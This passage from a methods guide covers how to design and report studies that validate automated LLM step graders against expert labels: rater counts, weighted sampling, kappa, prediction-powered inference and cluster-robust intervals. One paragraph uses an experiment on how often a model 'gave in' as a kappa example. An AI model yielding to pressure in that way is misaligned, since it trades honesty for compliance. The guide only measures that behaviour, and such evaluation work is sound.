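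Anand found the same kind of limit in benchmarks scored by language models. With a single judge, adding items can't reduce the error from that judge's bias toward some systems. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions, tests of six current judges with a common scoring prompt gave a maximum reliability of 0.80 for a single judge, just short of the target, and reaching the target required five judges. But the limit depends on the judge's task, and one judge was enough when judges chose the better of two answers instead of giving scores.

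A study tends to need more raters per item when its analysis accounts for how each rater behaves across items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) compared analyses that did this with one that did not. Accounting for rater behaviour raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 in one case, for a dataset on the safety of chatbot conversations, and from 9 to 20 in another, for a dataset on toxic language. People often disagree on these tasks, so the increase would probably be smaller for steps in mathematics.

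A D-study can also show how many traces researchers need to rank questions by difficulty. In the invented study, with two traces and one rater, that ranking had a reliability of only 0.23. With t traces per question and r raters, the components from that example give

reliability = 0.005 / [0.005 + 0.018/t + 0.003/r + 0.010/(tr)]

With one rater, even unlimited traces would raise this only to 0.63. Reaching 0.70 takes 36 traces per question with two raters, or 19 with three. That is far too much reading for experts, but it may be practical for automated graders if the components also describe how those graders differ.

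### Sampling more traces that contain errors

When most steps are correct, experts spend most of their time confirming correct steps. A study can find more errors for the same effort by choosing traces that are likely to contain them, such as those with a wrong final answer or a step the grader rejected. It then needs to weight the results to reflect the original mix of traces.

Suppose a grader has rejected at least one step in 200 of 1,000 traces. Experts read a random sample of 100 traces from these 200 and another 100 from the other 800. In the first sample they find 150 wrong steps, of which the grader caught 120. In the second they find 10, and the grader caught none.

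The unweighted hit rate is 120/160 = 75%. But each trace from the first group stands for two traces in the full set, and each from the second stands for eight. The weighted hit rate is

(120 × 2) / (150 × 2 + 10 × 8) = 63%

Skipping the second group would be even worse, because it contains every trace in which the grader flagged no errors. The weighted estimate depends heavily on the ten errors found there, so researchers shouldn't make that group too small.

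Weights also make overall averages less precise. For a quantity that doesn't differ between the two groups, these 200 traces give about as much information as 147 drawn at random. Choosing traces by their errors therefore suits a study mainly about errors, but not one mainly about overall agreement.

To calculate kappa for the original mixture, researchers weight each of the four counts before applying the usual formula. The validation by Ping and colleagues shows how much this can matter. In a sample where the judge used both verdicts equally often, a kappa of 0.866 means that the judge and the raters disagreed on about 7% of items. In the actual experiment, the judge thought that the model had given in on 4.65% of trials. At that rate, kappa would be about 0.53 if the disagreements were equally common for both verdicts. It would be 0.92 if they all occurred in trials where the judge thought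 that the model had given in, and 0.38 if they all occurred in the other trials. The kappa from the balanced sample doesn't show which of these values is closest.

### Pilot data and tuning

A pilot can estimate the values needed for the sample-size formulas, which are the share of wrong steps, the correlations within traces and questions, and the differences between experts. It should use complete traces, because the within-trace correlation can't be estimated from one labelled step per trace. With 20 questions, two traces per question and two experts, the estimates will be rough, so it is sensible to repeat the sample-size calculation with a higher correlation and a lower share of wrong steps. For the differences between experts, a plausible range is more useful than an estimate from two people.

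The grader also needs a pilot study. Messing recommends crossing a broad set of models with the other settings and checking how much the result changes when any one model is left out. This costs little because it needs no additional expert labels.

Researchers who rerun a grader to measure its random variation also have to check that it actually runs again. In Anand's experiment, the service that passed requests to the models was returning stored responses, so at first 99.8% of the repeated judgments were copies of earlier ones. Anyone analyzing those data would have concluded that the judges were perfectly consistent.

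A study needs separate validation questions even if the grader's prompt was changed only informally. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) counts rewording the prompt after reading through some disagreements as tuning. When there are several traces per question, all traces on the same question have to go into the same set. Otherwise, a prompt that the developers adjusted to a question in the development set will look better than it is when tested on another trace from that question.

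A pilot can also serve as the development set. Researchers can then use its labels both to plan the study and to improve the grader, and the main study uses new questions.

### Estimating an error rate with a grader's help

Some studies aim to learn how often a language model makes mistakes, rather than to validate a grader. Prediction-powered inference can estimate this by combining expert labels for perhaps a few hundred steps with a grader's labels, whose bias is unknown, for hundreds of thousands.

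Suppose a grader rejects 13% of 19,000 steps that no expert has seen. An expert labels another 1,000 randomly chosen steps and rejects 10% of them, while the grader rejects 12% of the same steps. On this evidence, the grader's rejection rate is two percentage points too high, so the corrected error rate is 13% − 2% = 11%.

The general formula, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) presents it, includes a weight λ:

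estimate = λ × (grader's rate on unlabelled steps) + (expert's rate − λ × grader's rate, both on labelled steps)

Setting λ = 1 gives the calculation above, and λ = 0 uses only the expert's labels. With λ = 0.5, the estimate is 0.5 × 13% + (10% − 0.5 × 12%) = 10.5%. For any fixed λ, the grader's bias cancels on average because the same bias appears in both samples. The choice of λ affects only the precision, and a weaker grader should have a smaller λ.

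The saving depends on the squared correlation between the grader's verdicts and the expert's, ρ². Arawjo's guide gives the number of expert labels that would be equally informative without a grader:

effective labels = L / [1 − ρ²(1 − L/N)]

L is the number of expert labels and N is the total number of steps. The grader in the invented study has a correlation of 0.56 with the expert, so ρ² is 0.31. With expert labels on 1,000 of 20,000 steps, the result is as precise as one from about 1,415 expert labels alone. A correlation of 0.80 would raise that number to about 2,550.

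In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) uses a similar calculation to plan how many labels to collect. Researchers first decide how many human labels they would need without a grader. If that number is 200 and ρ² is 0.70, then 65 human labels and 2,000 grader verdicts give the same precision. More grader verdicts could reduce the number of human labels by at most five, because the study would still need at least 200 × (1 − 0.70) = 60. With the invented grader's ρ² of 0.31, the study would need about 143 human labels instead of 65.

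A pilot that overestimates ρ² can leave the study with too few labels. If the researchers collect 65 labels because they expect a ρ² of 0.70, but the true value is 0.50, the study will have the precision of about 126 labels instead of 200. Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low value of ρ². The method also treats a single human rater's labels as correct, so it estimates how many steps that rater would reject.

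Researchers can assign more expert labels to material where the grader is less reliable, as long as they know each item's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly. In Kim's example, ρ² is 0.80 for one half of 1,000 items and 0.30 for the other half. The best plan uses 33 labels in the first half and 61 in the second, for a total of 94. By the same formula, an even split would need about 101, so the gain is small. A badly chosen split can need many more labels for the same precision, such as 150 in the first half and 45 in the second, for a total of 195.

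Arawjo built these methods into a software package called evalstats. Based on simulations, he recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, which makes estimates about as precise as having one and a half times as many human labels, and considers a grader below 0.2 not worth using for this purpose. The package reports no corrected statistics with fewer than 15 human labels per condition, and he advises collecting at least 30. With 30 labels, 300 grader scores and a ρ² of 0.4, the grader adds only as much precision as about 17 extra human labels.

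He also shows why the correction is needed even when agreement is good. Six language models scored 860 essays on four topics, and their average score had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with human raters on a sample of the essays. An ordinary test on the models' scores found a significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), but trained raters' scores for all the essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). The models had favoured one topic and marked down another. After correction with 30 human-rated essays per topic, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31). A step grader could mislead in the same way if it were more lenient towards one language model's style than another's.

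As with AltRA-Test, the minimum of 30 refers to independent items. At a design effect of 3.3, 30 independent labels correspond to about 100 steps, which could come from just five questions. The standard interval for prediction-powered inference also assumes independence. Broska and Howes (2026), in *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference*, tested it on clustered images from television news, in which a face-recognition system identified politicians. The 95% intervals contained the true value less than 60% of the time.

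Their corrected version adds up the errors within each cluster and calculates the uncertainty from how much these totals vary. It could reach the intended 95% without a bootstrap. For a step grader, the clusters would be questions, and the method needs many of them. It also allows partly labeled clusters if every item in a cluster has the same chance of being selected for labeling, independently of the others. When experts read whole traces, the steps they label aren't selected independently, so the simplest way to meet this condition is to choose questions at random and label all their traces.

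### A protocol for design and reporting

For a grader like the one in the invented study, a reasonable plan is 150 questions with two traces each, with two of five experts reading both traces for each question. This should estimate kappa for these experts to within about 0.10 and give some evidence about other experts. It takes 600 readings, or 100 hours if each takes ten minutes. At the 90 minutes per solution that Pandit and colleagues reported for competition problems, it would take 900 hours. Most researchers would then have to accept a wider margin or a narrower claim.

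To design the study:

1. Write down the claim, the kinds of questions and experts it covers, and the margin or threshold that would change a decision.
2. Set aside some questions for a pilot and for tuning the grader, and don't use them again.
3. Calculate the number of independent steps, multiply it by a cautious design effect and convert the result into questions. Use one or two traces per question unless the claim concerns differences between traces.
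4. Recruit at least three experts for any claim about experts in general, and preferably five. Rotate them so that two read each question.
5. Choose questions at random. If the study oversamples traces with errors, record each trace's chance of selection.
6. Fix the grader's model version, prompt, threshold and number of runs before the main study.
7. Have the experts label complete traces separately, without seeing the grader's verdicts, and keep their original labels even if they later discuss them.

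Arawjo's checklist for studies with language models as judges covers the grader's configuration, the sampling and the recruitment of raters. For a step grader, a full report contains:

1. The numbers of questions, traces, steps and experts, the rule for dividing traces into steps, and the rule for labelling steps after an error.
2. The planned sample size and the assumptions behind it, next to the correlations and share of wrong steps that the study actually found.
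3. The four counts for the grader with each expert and for each pair of experts, with kappa and specific agreement on wrong steps.
4. Intervals that keep each question's data together, and a statement of whether they allow for the choice of experts.
5. Any sampling weights, with the weighted and unweighted results.
6. The number of disputed or excluded traces, and the grader's results on those that at least one expert labelled.
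7. The labels themselves, with identifiers for question, trace, step and expert, so that others can recalculate the results and plan the next study from them.
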